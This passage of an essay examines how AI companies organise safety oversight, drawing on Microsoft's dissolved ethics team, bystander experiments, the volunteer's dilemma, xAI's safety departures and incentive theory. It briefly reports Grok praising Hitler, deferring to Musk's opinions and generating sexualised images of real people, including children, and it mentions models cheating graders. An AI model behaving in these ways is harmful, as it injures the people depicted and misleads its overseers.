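*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar situation in 26 interviews, held in late 2019, with practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Most described organisations that acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. One interviewee said that new concerns ran into the question "Whose job is this?" Working inside product teams gave some interviewees access to the product, but they had to report their results as clicks, new users or customer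 losses, which often had little to do with their goals.

The people interviewed in these studies did not favour one place in the company for ethics staff. Rakova and colleagues' participants welcomed specialists embedded in product groups, and also specialists who worked across several groups or closely with lawyers and policy staff. Most wanted their companies to require a responsible-AI review before releasing any new feature. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees struggled to decide whether ethics belonged in legal, policy, research, safety or product design. It was often unclear whether the person in charge should report to a chief technical officer or to an outward-facing executive such as the chief executive or chief lawyer. Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained mainly about a lack of support from senior leaders. They wanted money, compulsory early reviews and the authority to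 demand changes before a launch, all of which a company could grant to either a separate team or embedded staff.

Distance can cause trouble even for a team with no power to forbid anything. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) describes a temporary group that built AI tools at a large Norwegian financial organisation. The study draws on 15 interviews, ten days observing the group, and another ten observing the permanent product team that would take over its work. The group did well partly because it was separate and could experiment freely, and because its data scientists had become full members instead of internal consultants. But getting its work adopted depended on the product team, which had different plans and priorities and worked elsewhere. A safety or ethics team, which brings warnings instead of new features, is likely to have at least as much trouble.

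### Starting again after each reorganisation

Both central and embedded specialists depend heavily on knowing the right people. Before presenting results to a product team, one interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study would find out who had influence there and make sure that person was in the room. Rakova and colleagues' participants also relied on personal relationships to learn what was going on and to get anything done.

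Frequent reorganisations destroy those relationships. The intern who studied friction had three bosses in three months, and nobody could tell him what the company had already tried. He thought his managers were experimenting on the organisation chart as if it were a web page, making small changes whenever a number might improve. Ali and colleagues list constant reorganisation as one of three main barriers to ethics work, along with the priority given to launches and the demand for measurable results. Product teams found the reorganisations stressful too.

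Frequent reorganisation weakens the case for both embedded and separate safety teams. The health physicist in Huising's study who could tell when a laboratory was close to a discovery had worked at the university for 40 years. Safety staff who are moved next to the model developers have a chance to gain that kind of knowledge, but they lose it if the company moves them again the following year. A separate team whose contacts keep changing jobs has to keep building relationships with new people who are working to deadlines. Metcalf and colleagues count reorganisations that create a new ethics initiative among the ways a company can display its seriousness without changing its products, which is a reason to be suspicious when companies announce them.

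### What has improved since

Most of those interviews took place before AI companies grew to their present size. The broadest recent survey, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025 and is more encouraging. Early studies mostly described individual advocates improvising, while studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, established tests and standard documents. Many teams now look for bias in their data while they are still deciding what problem a product should solve. Older studies often found that teams ignored bias at that stage. At some companies, managers now judge staff partly on how well they document a model's behaviour.

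The reviewers also found that employer support remained uneven. In finance, health care and recruitment, where the law already restricts discrimination, companies often formally required fairness testing but assigned no one with the expertise to do it. It was often unclear who was responsible for documentation, and some practitioners feared that it would become a compliance exercise.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which has an interest in the subject, although the general picture draws on work by many other groups. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the 161 studies relied mainly on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. The studies most often examined fairness testing, explaining models' decisions and documentation, which are quite different from testing whether a frontier model would deceive its operators. So researchers have good evidence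 of how practitioners feel about their position in a company, but very little that compares the products of companies with central teams and companies with embedded ones.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft moved most members of one of its responsible AI teams to other parts of the company, then closed what was left of the team. The main account is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023), which draws on current and former employees, a recording of an internal meeting and a statement from the company.

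Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote principles and rules, and an Ethics and Society team, which helped product staff apply them. A former member of the team said people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team's job, the former member said, was to show them how and to write rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

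In October 2022 (not 2020, as some accounts say), Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, attributed the change to very high pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society, and he declined. He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the energy going into the product teams and the central hub giving up some of its responsibilities.

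Google's Sundar Pichai later used similar language about moving responsible-AI staff closer to the models. Montgomery gave a different reason. He was passing on pressure to ship, and in the remarks Platformer published he did not claim that the transferred staff would catch problems earlier.

The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the cut, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The closure was part of layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

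The team had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The team's testers had found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Platformer did not report what the modifications were, so it is unclear how much of the advice the company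 took.

Microsoft responded to the closure story by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice, and that its total investment in this work was growing. The statement, as Platformer quoted it, included no figures for either increase. Platformer noted that three groups at the company were still working on the subject.

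Supporters of integration can cite much of this history. The image tool launched in the same month as the cut, so the team probably had most of its staff when it wrote the memo. According to the employees, the team gave an accurate warning and proposed a practical remedy, but the company shipped the product without that remedy. A specialist on the Image Creator team might have built the name filter months earlier. A team of thirty was also unlikely to be able to cover a company that was adding OpenAI's models to all its products.

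Critics can answer that Microsoft dispersed the team just when the company most needed people to ask for more time. Integration left a central group of seven, which was too small to do its job and easier to close than a group of 30. The team's position also made the closure possible. It belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation, and the executive who broke it up was himself under pressure to put models in customers' hands. In that respect it was more like a safety group that reports to a head of research than an independent one.

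Platformer did not report whether the people who moved continued to work on ethics, who judged their performance, or whether they changed any product. Without that information, we can't tell whether Microsoft integrated its ethics work in October 2022 or reduced it.

### What a separate team would need

To avoid being bypassed, a team has to hear about products while they are still ideas. Reviewers who come in late can ask for changes, but the company has already built the product. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described cases in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who compared several proposed AI products, weighing ethical risks together with commercial goals. They rejected some proposals mainly on ethical grounds, before much work had gone into them.

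A few companies make early contact compulsory. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described an impact assessment that every product team completes at the start of development. If the answers reveal a sensitive use, a committee must review and approve the product. Interviewees who worked under this system generally liked it, though they were a small minority of the sample.

The team also needs the right to get information without being invited. For a frontier model, that would mean standing access to design documents, the launch calendar and training results, and automatic notice when developers give a model a new tool or a new group of users. In the email example, the team could then have seen in January that the assistant would send messages without asking. Access to documents doesn't replace what the team learns by working alongside people, but it makes the team less dependent on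 the goodwill of a manager who would prefer not to hear from it.

Finally, the team needs a place in the launch review. A data scientist in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues had repeatedly proposed a fairness checklist, and the company had always rejected it. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment that every product team already had to complete before launch. After that, nobody needed persuading, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist did not think the arrangement would last without more support from senior leaders. Everyone in the study who used this tactic worked at a company with more than 25,000 employees and a strong existing privacy process.

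Reviewers' authority to act on a bad result matters as much as their position. Amazon's safety framework for frontier models requires the company to review test results during the launch process, and its senior leaders make the final decision. One of the executives who receives alarming results is the head of the model development team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on whether the company had designated people to advise and challenge management about risk, because it found no clear mention of any. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran for people interested in responsible AI, several of the 13 discussion groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could overrule.

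The rank of ethics staff also matters. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. He thought companies often gave this task to people too junior to make the decision.

None of these rights removes the limit the director pointed out. A small team still has to choose which launches to examine closely, and an impact assessment leaves part of that choice to the product team that fills it in. A manager who wants to avoid a delay can describe a risky product as routine, so the safety team needs enough staff and access to check some products nobody has flagged.

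## Why a duty shared by everyone may go undone

A small safety team can't look closely at every launch, so a company might ask all its employees to watch for danger. A thousand people should notice more problems than a dozen would, but each knows the others are watching too and may leave it to one of them to speak up. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the weaker sense of duty each person feels when many others could act.

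### A seizure over the intercom

The psychologists Darley and Latané tested the idea that a shared duty may go undone in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), after newspapers claimed that 38 people had watched a murder in New York without calling the police. The claim was wrong, but the experiment doesn't depend on it.

Students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. Early on, each student heard a young man admit that he was prone to seizures. Later she heard him have one, stammering, choking and asking for help. His voice and the others were recordings. The researchers varied how many other people she thought were listening, and timed how long she took to leave her room and find the assistant down the corridor.

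Of the 13 students who thought only they could hear the victim, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out, about two minutes into the seizure. The figure was 62% among the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31% among the 13 who thought four others were. Within six minutes, all the students who thought only they could hear him had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening.

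Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. So a company can't find out whether responsibility has diffused by asking employees if they feel responsible for safety, since they may all sincerely answer yes.

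The researchers suggested that listeners share both the duty to act and the blame for doing nothing, and that each can assume somebody else is already dealing with the emergency. An engineer who notices a model behaving oddly in a test can likewise assume that the testing team is dealing with it. If the model later does harm, nobody will single her out for keeping quiet.

### One bystander or five

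The victim needs only one person to help him, though. If each of n listeners acts independently with probability P, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − P)^n

Based on the response rates at the moment the victim's microphone cut out, his chance of getting help was 85% with one listener, 86% with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69⁵). Five hesitant listeners were therefore about as likely to get him help as one who felt fully responsible. The experiment suggests that a company gains much less from extra watchers than their number implies, though it does not prove the slogan wrong.

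The larger groups were also slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped by a lone listener and no chance of having been helped by a group of five. After the first minute, the chance was high for every group size. Delay matters a great deal in a launch week, because an objection raised after the release can't keep the model from the public.

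The calculation assumes that bystanders don't influence each other. The students on the intercom could not, but colleagues who share an office do. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. About three-quarters of those sitting alone reported it. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody did, even though the smoke was irritating their eyes. The groups were therefore less likely to report the smoke than a student sitting alone. Each student saw two others carrying on calmly, and they settled on harmless explanations such as a leaking air conditioner. A new employee who sees experienced colleagues shrug at a strange test result has the same reason to think it harmless.

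Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, final version 2020) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Help was more likely when more people were present. The footage came from city centres full of bars and nightclubs, so some of the helpers may have been drunk. The study also can't establish what caused people to step in, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*.

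Witnesses to a street fight can easily tell what is happening and whether somebody has intervened. Faults in an AI model are usually more like the smoke. Few people see the evidence, they disagree about what it means, and they can't easily tell whether anyone has acted on it. This suggests that a shared duty will work best for obvious faults, such as a chatbot that insults its users, and worst for subtle ones.

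### The volunteer's dilemma

The students risked little more than embarrassment, but an employee who objects to a launch may lose a promotion. *Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Diekmann (1985), describes a game that accounts for such losses.

Suppose N employees know a model has a serious fault. If at least one of them objects, the company fixes the fault and each employee gains U. Anyone who objects loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody objects, nobody gains anything. Each employee would rather object than let the fault through, but would prefer that a colleague object instead. Each employee's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

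If the employees are all alike and can't consult each other, each will object with some probability. In equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing her behaviour alone, objecting and keeping quiet must be equally attractive. Objecting brings U − K for certain. Keeping quiet brings U unless the other N − 1 people also keep quiet. If q is the chance that any one person keeps quiet, then

U − K = U(1 − q^(N−1))

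which gives q^(N−1) = K/U. The chance that all N keep quiet is q^N, or

(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

The table gives the results when objecting costs a person 30% of what she gains from having the fault fixed.

| People who know of the fault | Chance that each one objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

Suppose each employee gains U if anyone objects, and whoever objects loses K. In equilibrium, each person becomes less likely to object as the group grows, and the extra people don't make up for it, so the chance that nobody objects rises towards K/U. Each employee can expect U − K, the same as if she always objected, so she gains nothing on average from having colleagues who could object instead.

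If everyone knows that objecting is one particular employee's job, her colleagues will leave it to her. She then gets U − K if she objects and nothing if she doesn't, so she objects, and the chance of no one speaking up falls to zero. The company has settled who will act without changing anyone's payoffs. This is also an equilibrium, since no colleague gains by objecting as well. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only when the players can talk freely. A team that ends each meeting by agreeing who will raise a problem is using that solution.

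Naming an owner can also be worse than naming nobody. If she would lose more by objecting than she would gain from getting the fault fixed, she will keep quiet, and so will everyone who was relying on her. Reducing what an objector stands to lose helps with or without an owner. With ten people and no owner, halving K/U, the ratio of that loss to the gain from a fix, from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the chance that nobody objects from 26% to 12%. An employer can reduce the loss by having someone other than the manager she is obstructing decide her pay and promotion.

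### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that everyone already knows about the fault. In a real company somebody has to look for it first, and looking takes time that could go into work the employee's manager rewards. Each employee can also leave the looking to others, and the temptation may be stronger than with objecting, because colleagues can hear an objection but can't tell how carefully anyone has read the test results. If only one specialist understands a result, she is its owner in practice, but she may not read it if nobody has given her a reason to.

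Diekmann's game also assumes that one volunteer is enough. In a company, managers can ignore a lone objector, and if they do, a named owner needs the power to delay a launch as well as the duty to object to it.

Real employees differ in how much they care and how much they stand to lose. Diekmann later analysed players who differ in these ways and found that the good outcome need not become less likely as the group grows. Oddly, the equilibrium also implied that people with less to lose by acting or a stronger interest in the outcome would be more likely to hold back, but he doubted that real people behave like that. Frontier AI companies employ many people who worry about the technology, and some of them will speak up without a safety title. This favours sharing the duty, as long as those people stay.

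*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes the game so that the burden on each volunteer shrinks as more people volunteer. It finds that a larger group can then be more likely to succeed, provided the burden is low enough to begin with. Employees who sign a joint letter are in this position, because it is harder for a manager to punish two hundred critics than one.

Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and Darley and Latané's own figures imply that the victim's chance of help barely changed with group size. The last column of the table is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast. The claims that each person does less as the group grows, and that naming an owner is an easy remedy if she can bear the consequences of acting, are better supported.

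### Assigned responsibility in 708 workplaces

Some evidence on giving a duty an owner comes from employers' efforts to promote more women and black people into management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the measures those workplaces had adopted.

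Some employers had assigned responsibility for diversity to a full-time manager, a department or a committee, or had drawn up an affirmative action plan. Others had tried to change how managers think through diversity training and evaluations, and others had set up mentoring and networking programmes. Training and evaluations did the least to increase the share of women and black people in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and assigning responsibility brought the broadest gains. The other measures also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility.

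The last result matters most for AI companies, because it suggests that they don't have to choose between teaching everyone about safety and making someone responsible for it. The training may depend on someone having that responsibility, and the forgotten statistical training at Eastman Chemical fits this pattern.

The comparison has limits. An employer can count its managers every year to see whether diversity is improving, but no company can count the disasters its safety staff prevented. Promotions are also frequent and fairly routine, while a decision to stop a launch is rare and expensive. Employers that made someone responsible for diversity may already have cared more about it, although following the same workplaces over time reduces this problem. The study also counted committees as a way of assigning responsibility, so it doesn't show that one person does better than several. It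 didn't test whether the person responsible should belong to the department whose decisions she is trying to change.

### Musk's defence of xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, promising a safer alternative to OpenAI. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI, and that month at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving, according to *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026). One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Norman Mu, who led a safety team working on post-training and reasoning, and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, also left.

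Two former employees then spoke anonymously to The Verge, a technology news site, about the company. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let the safety team go and that little review remained apart from basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said engineers sent changes straight to the public product, and for a long time no human reviewed them. He also claimed that Musk saw safety as censorship and so was trying to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, "more unhinged".

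The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted some of these remarks on X, and he records Musk's answer in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. "Because everyone's job is safety," Musk wrote, adding, "It's not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders." He wrote that "Tesla has no safety team and is the safest car" and made the same claim for SpaceX and its rocket. He also said that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to fly astronauts.

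Musk seemed to accept that xAI had no safety department, since he began with "because". His complaint about powerless departments is reasonable. Ethics staff at other technology companies have often been unable to change a product, and a department that managers ignore may be worse than none if other employees rely on it to raise objections. But abolishing the department helps only if somebody else takes up the duty and is able to carry it out.

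"You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," the second former employee said, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If he was right, objecting at xAI carried a greater personal risk than almost anyone would accept, and the volunteer's dilemma predicts that employees will stay silent however widely the company shares the duty. But the accounts of two anonymous former employees can't establish what most of their colleagues experienced, and Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to improve the "speed of execution".

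### The safety staff at Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's examples don't support his argument. Mowshowitz pointed out that Tesla has an Environmental, Health & Safety team and that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team.

The SpaceX teams are stronger evidence against Musk's argument than Tesla's team is. Mission assurance is the space industry's name for specialist work to check that a vehicle will do what it should, which is close to what safety testers do for an AI model. Departments with the same name as Tesla's team mostly protect workers and the area around a plant, so we can infer little from it about who checks the cars. Mowshowitz also disputed that Tesla makes the safest car, but his evidence, that several chatbots had picked Mazda or Volvo, doesn't settle the matter.

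SpaceX and Tesla also face outside checks. NASA certified Dragon before relying on it for regular crew flights, and American regulators can order a carmaker to recall a model. No US agency had to approve xAI's Grok. Rocket engineers also learn quickly about their mistakes because the rocket fails in front of them, while an AI model that gives dangerous help to one user in a million may do so for months before anyone notices.

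According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported worker injuries at SpaceX in 2023, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its workers extensively. These injuries don't show that the company's rockets are unsafe, but they make it harder to cite SpaceX as proof that a shared duty is enough.

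### What xAI did while it had a safety team

Several of xAI's best-known lapses happened before the February departures, so critics can't blame all of them on the lack of a safety team.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

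The same month, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, then found that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the internet and repeated the "MechaHitler" joke. When asked for an opinion, Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI said it investigated at once, changed the instructions it gives the model and published them. Any employee could have asked Grok its surname before the launch, and xAI has not explained why nobody noticed the problem.

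xAI published a safety policy in August and soon broke it by releasing a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, The Information reported, citing company documents. The breach came to light because Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a watchdog called AI Lab Watch, compared the company's conduct with its policy. He had made it his job to check.

The worst episode came that winter, when users asked Grok to undress people in photographs and it produced more than a million sexualised images, some of them of children. Think Intelligence's *The AI world just got wilder this week* attributes the figure to a New York Times investigation. The European Union opened a formal inquiry, California sent a cease-and-desist order, India issued an order and Britain's communications regulator began investigating, according to Blasting News' *xAI* (2026).

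The first of The Verge's two sources blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content partly on the loss of the safety team. The timing doesn't fit easily, because Mu and Stark announced their departures in February, after the scandal. But Mowshowitz says turnover in xAI's safety jobs had been high for some time, so the team may have shrunk before its leaders left. Without staff numbers, outsiders can't tell how much difference any earlier losses made.

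In his farewell message, Mu listed the company's first risk management framework, first model cards (reports much like system cards) and first rounds of safety training among the department's work. These were modest achievements for a frontier company, and the framework was the kind of document that xAI was accused of violating. But they were real work, so it is hard to justify calling the department "fake", even if it had as little power as Musk implied.

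### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership post, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety, and that Ba, his supervisor, fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried, and no court has ruled on his claims. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, had named Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit.

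According to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba flouted his directives. If that is true, the manager who decided whether the testing happened did not act on Musk's belief that safety was everyone's job. Kim acted as though safety was his job too, and by his own account he lost his position for it. Other employees who heard about this would have learned something about the size of K. xAI had a safety team when Kim objected, but that did not protect him.

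### The posts xAI advertised and its later promises

xAI has not always left safety to everyone. An undated advertisement, now closed, for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Bastrop, Texas, sought somebody to lead a team of analysts who would train Grok to enforce the company's rules, act on prohibited content and handle appeals. The advertisement also mentions minimising existential risks and says that experience of attacking models to find their weaknesses would be useful. Most of the work is the kind that social media companies call content moderation, and it largely concerns what users do after a release. The advertisement does not give the manager any say over whether a model launches.

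In March 2026, when only two of xAI's 12 founders remained, Musk said that the company "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*). That spring, xAI signed a voluntary agreement that lets the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*). In July, Musk proposed that leading AI companies review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

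By September Musk was saying on a podcast that the danger of AI was "very significant" (quoted in Legum 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). The government agreement and the peer-review proposal would both have specialists outside xAI look for faults in Grok, so he evidently thinks a frontier model needs examiners who did not build it. But outside testers see the model for a limited time and depend on what the company shows them, and neither measure gives anyone inside xAI the job of acting on what they find.

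## When one team must both ship a model and find its faults

A company that makes an employee responsible for finding a model's faults must also decide what other work she does. If her team also ships the model, she usually has launch work too, such as preparing training data or getting a new version ready for customers. Her manager can easily see whether she has finished that work, but not whether she has looked hard for faults, because a researcher who reports none may have searched for a month or hardly at all.

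The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure one task much better than another. One example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

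### A forty-hour week

Suppose a post-training researcher splits a 40-hour week between launch work and fault-finding. She worries about the model and likes looking for faults, up to a point. After F hours of fault-finding, one more hour is worth 80 − 4F dollars more to her than an hour of launch work. The first hour is therefore worth $80 more, and after 20 hours the two kinds of work are worth the same to her. On a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours on each.

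The company then offers her a bonus of b dollars for each hour's worth of launch work she completes. She moves hours from fault-finding to launch work until the next hour of fault-finding is worth exactly the bonus she would lose by doing it. That happens when 80 − 4F = b, so F = 20 − b/4. The table uses these invented numbers. Its last column multiplies her launch hours by her fault-finding hours, assuming that a finished model is worth nothing to the company if nobody has checked it.

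| Bonus per hour of launch work | Hours on launch work | Hours on fault-finding | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $20 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $40 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $60 | 35 | 5 | 175 |
| $80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in the bonus gets the company more of the launch work it wants but leaves it worse off. The researcher still works 40 hours in every row and cares about faults as much as she did before, but she now gives up more money for each hour she spends looking for them. The same thing can happen without a cash bonus. If managers promote the people who ship, a researcher who spends Thursday looking for deception gives up some of her chance of promotion.

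Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study a harsher case, in which the worker doesn't mind how she divides her time. She will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary and split it however her employer asks, but if one task carries even a tiny bonus, she spends all her time on it. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if it can measure the other task well. They think this explains why home remodelling contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can tell when the work is late but can't easily judge how carefully it is done. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality, often reward punctuality.

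The company could try rewarding fault-finding as well, but it would need something to count. If it pays for each fault, it will get many trivial faults. If it pays for clean test results, it gives people a reason not to look. An unreliable measure also turns part of the researcher's pay into a gamble. In the model, she needs extra pay of

½ r b² σ²

to accept a bonus b, where r is how much she dislikes risk and σ² is the amount of random error in the measure. Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples this cost, and if nobody can measure the task at all, no bonus is worth offering. A small reward for fault-finding beside a large one for launches doesn't help much, because the worker who is indifferent between the tasks will still put all her time into the one that pays more. The employer has to hold down the reward for the task it can measure because of the task it can't.

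### Weaker rewards, rules and separate jobs

The simplest remedy is to weaken the launch reward. In the table, cutting the bonus from $60 to $20 moves ten hours back to fault-finding, and the company doesn't need a new way to measure faults. At an AI company, this would mean telling the safety staff in a post-training team that a missed launch date will not count against them, and keeping that promise when someone misses one.

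Employers can also use rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an office may ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. They expect more such rules in jobs where performance is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a company might bar post-training researchers from launch work on two set days a week. A manager could check that far more easily than whether they were being careful.

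The remedy most relevant to the debate over safety teams is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers and many small tasks, the employer should make one person solely responsible for each task, because a bonus on a shared task exposes both people to errors in measuring it. The reason for naming an owner is different in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, where everyone hopes that a colleague will act. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The worker with the easily measured tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder.

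If the company in the example hires two researchers and pays neither a bonus, it gets 40 hours of launch work and 40 hours of fault-finding, whether both researchers do a mix or each does only one kind of work. With separate jobs, though, it can pay the launch researcher a bonus to work 50 hours without losing any fault-finding time. The same bonus would draw both researchers away from looking for faults if their jobs were mixed.

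A team that must both ship a model and find its faults has good reason to give somebody only the second task, but this doesn't require a separate department. She could sit beside the launch researcher, as long as her manager never assigns her launch work or judges her by how the launch goes. That condition is hard to keep when the manager is responsible for the launch.

The theory has some support from business. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. Selling electronic components is very different from testing AI models, though, and Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks into jobs. A worker who produces something also determines much of its quality, so no employer can entirely separate responsibility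 for production from responsibility for quality.

### Advocates for opposite causes

Separate jobs may also produce better information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that people assigned to opposing causes can gather information better than one neutral person. A neutral investigator has no reason to favour either side, but she may also have no reason to keep looking.

Suppose a company's directors are deciding whether to release a model widely, release it to a few customers or hold it back. Without further evidence, they would choose the limited release. An investigator can search for a strong reason to release it widely and for a strong reason to hold it back, and each search succeeds half the time. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the directors stay with the limited release. The directors can't see how hard anyone has searched, so they can tie rewards only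 to the decision.

If they reward one investigator for a limited release, she can earn the reward by doing nothing. So they reward her when her evidence leads them to choose one of the other two options. With one search, she has a 50% chance of earning the reward. With two, she earns it only if exactly one succeeds, and the chance of that is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5), which is also 50%, so the second search gains her nothing. If each search succeeded more than half the time, a second search would reduce her chance, because a second discovery would cancel the first.

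The directors could instead appoint two people and reward one when they release the model widely and the other when they hold it back. Someone who doesn't search can't win. If both search, each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens 25% of the time. Both therefore have a reason to search, and the directors hear the case for each side.

An advocate also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts her case, so the directors depend on her opponent to find it. In an AI company, the two sides would be unequal. The people who want to launch have test scores, revenue forecasts and most of the engineers. The case for delay would be left to a few safety researchers, who may need permission to read the training logs. The theory also requires the company to reward the safety advocate when she stops a launch. Few companies are likely to do that, and one that did would tempt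 her to exaggerate the risks.

### What separate jobs lose

Separating the jobs can also lose knowledge. A researcher who writes a grader for coding tasks learns how a model might cheat. A colleague whose only job is to find faults must learn this from the researcher, who has to stop work to explain it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their account of separate jobs leaves this out. Their more general model suggests that it matters when doing one task makes the other easier for the worker. Rewarding the task she is measured on can then also increase her effort on the one she isn't, so the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. If drilling spelling made it easier to teach good writing, for example, paying teachers by test scores would do less harm.

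It isn't enough, however, for the two tasks to be more valuable to the employer together, because the worker responds to her own effort and rewards. That weakens a common defence of integration, that safety and product quality go together because customers want reliable models. Reliability may raise the company's revenue and still give a researcher no reason to spend time looking for faults. Supporters have a better argument when they say that building a model makes its faults quicker to find, since that reduces the researcher's own effort.

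How much quicker a builder is than an outsider probably depends on the fault. Writing a grader is excellent preparation for catching a model that cheats it, but doesn't teach the biology needed to judge whether a model can help with a pathogen. A builder may even be worse than an outsider at finding some faults, because she tests the situations she had in mind when she built the model. A company could reasonably have the builders look for grader cheating and give other faults to people with no launch work.

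### The update that flattered its users

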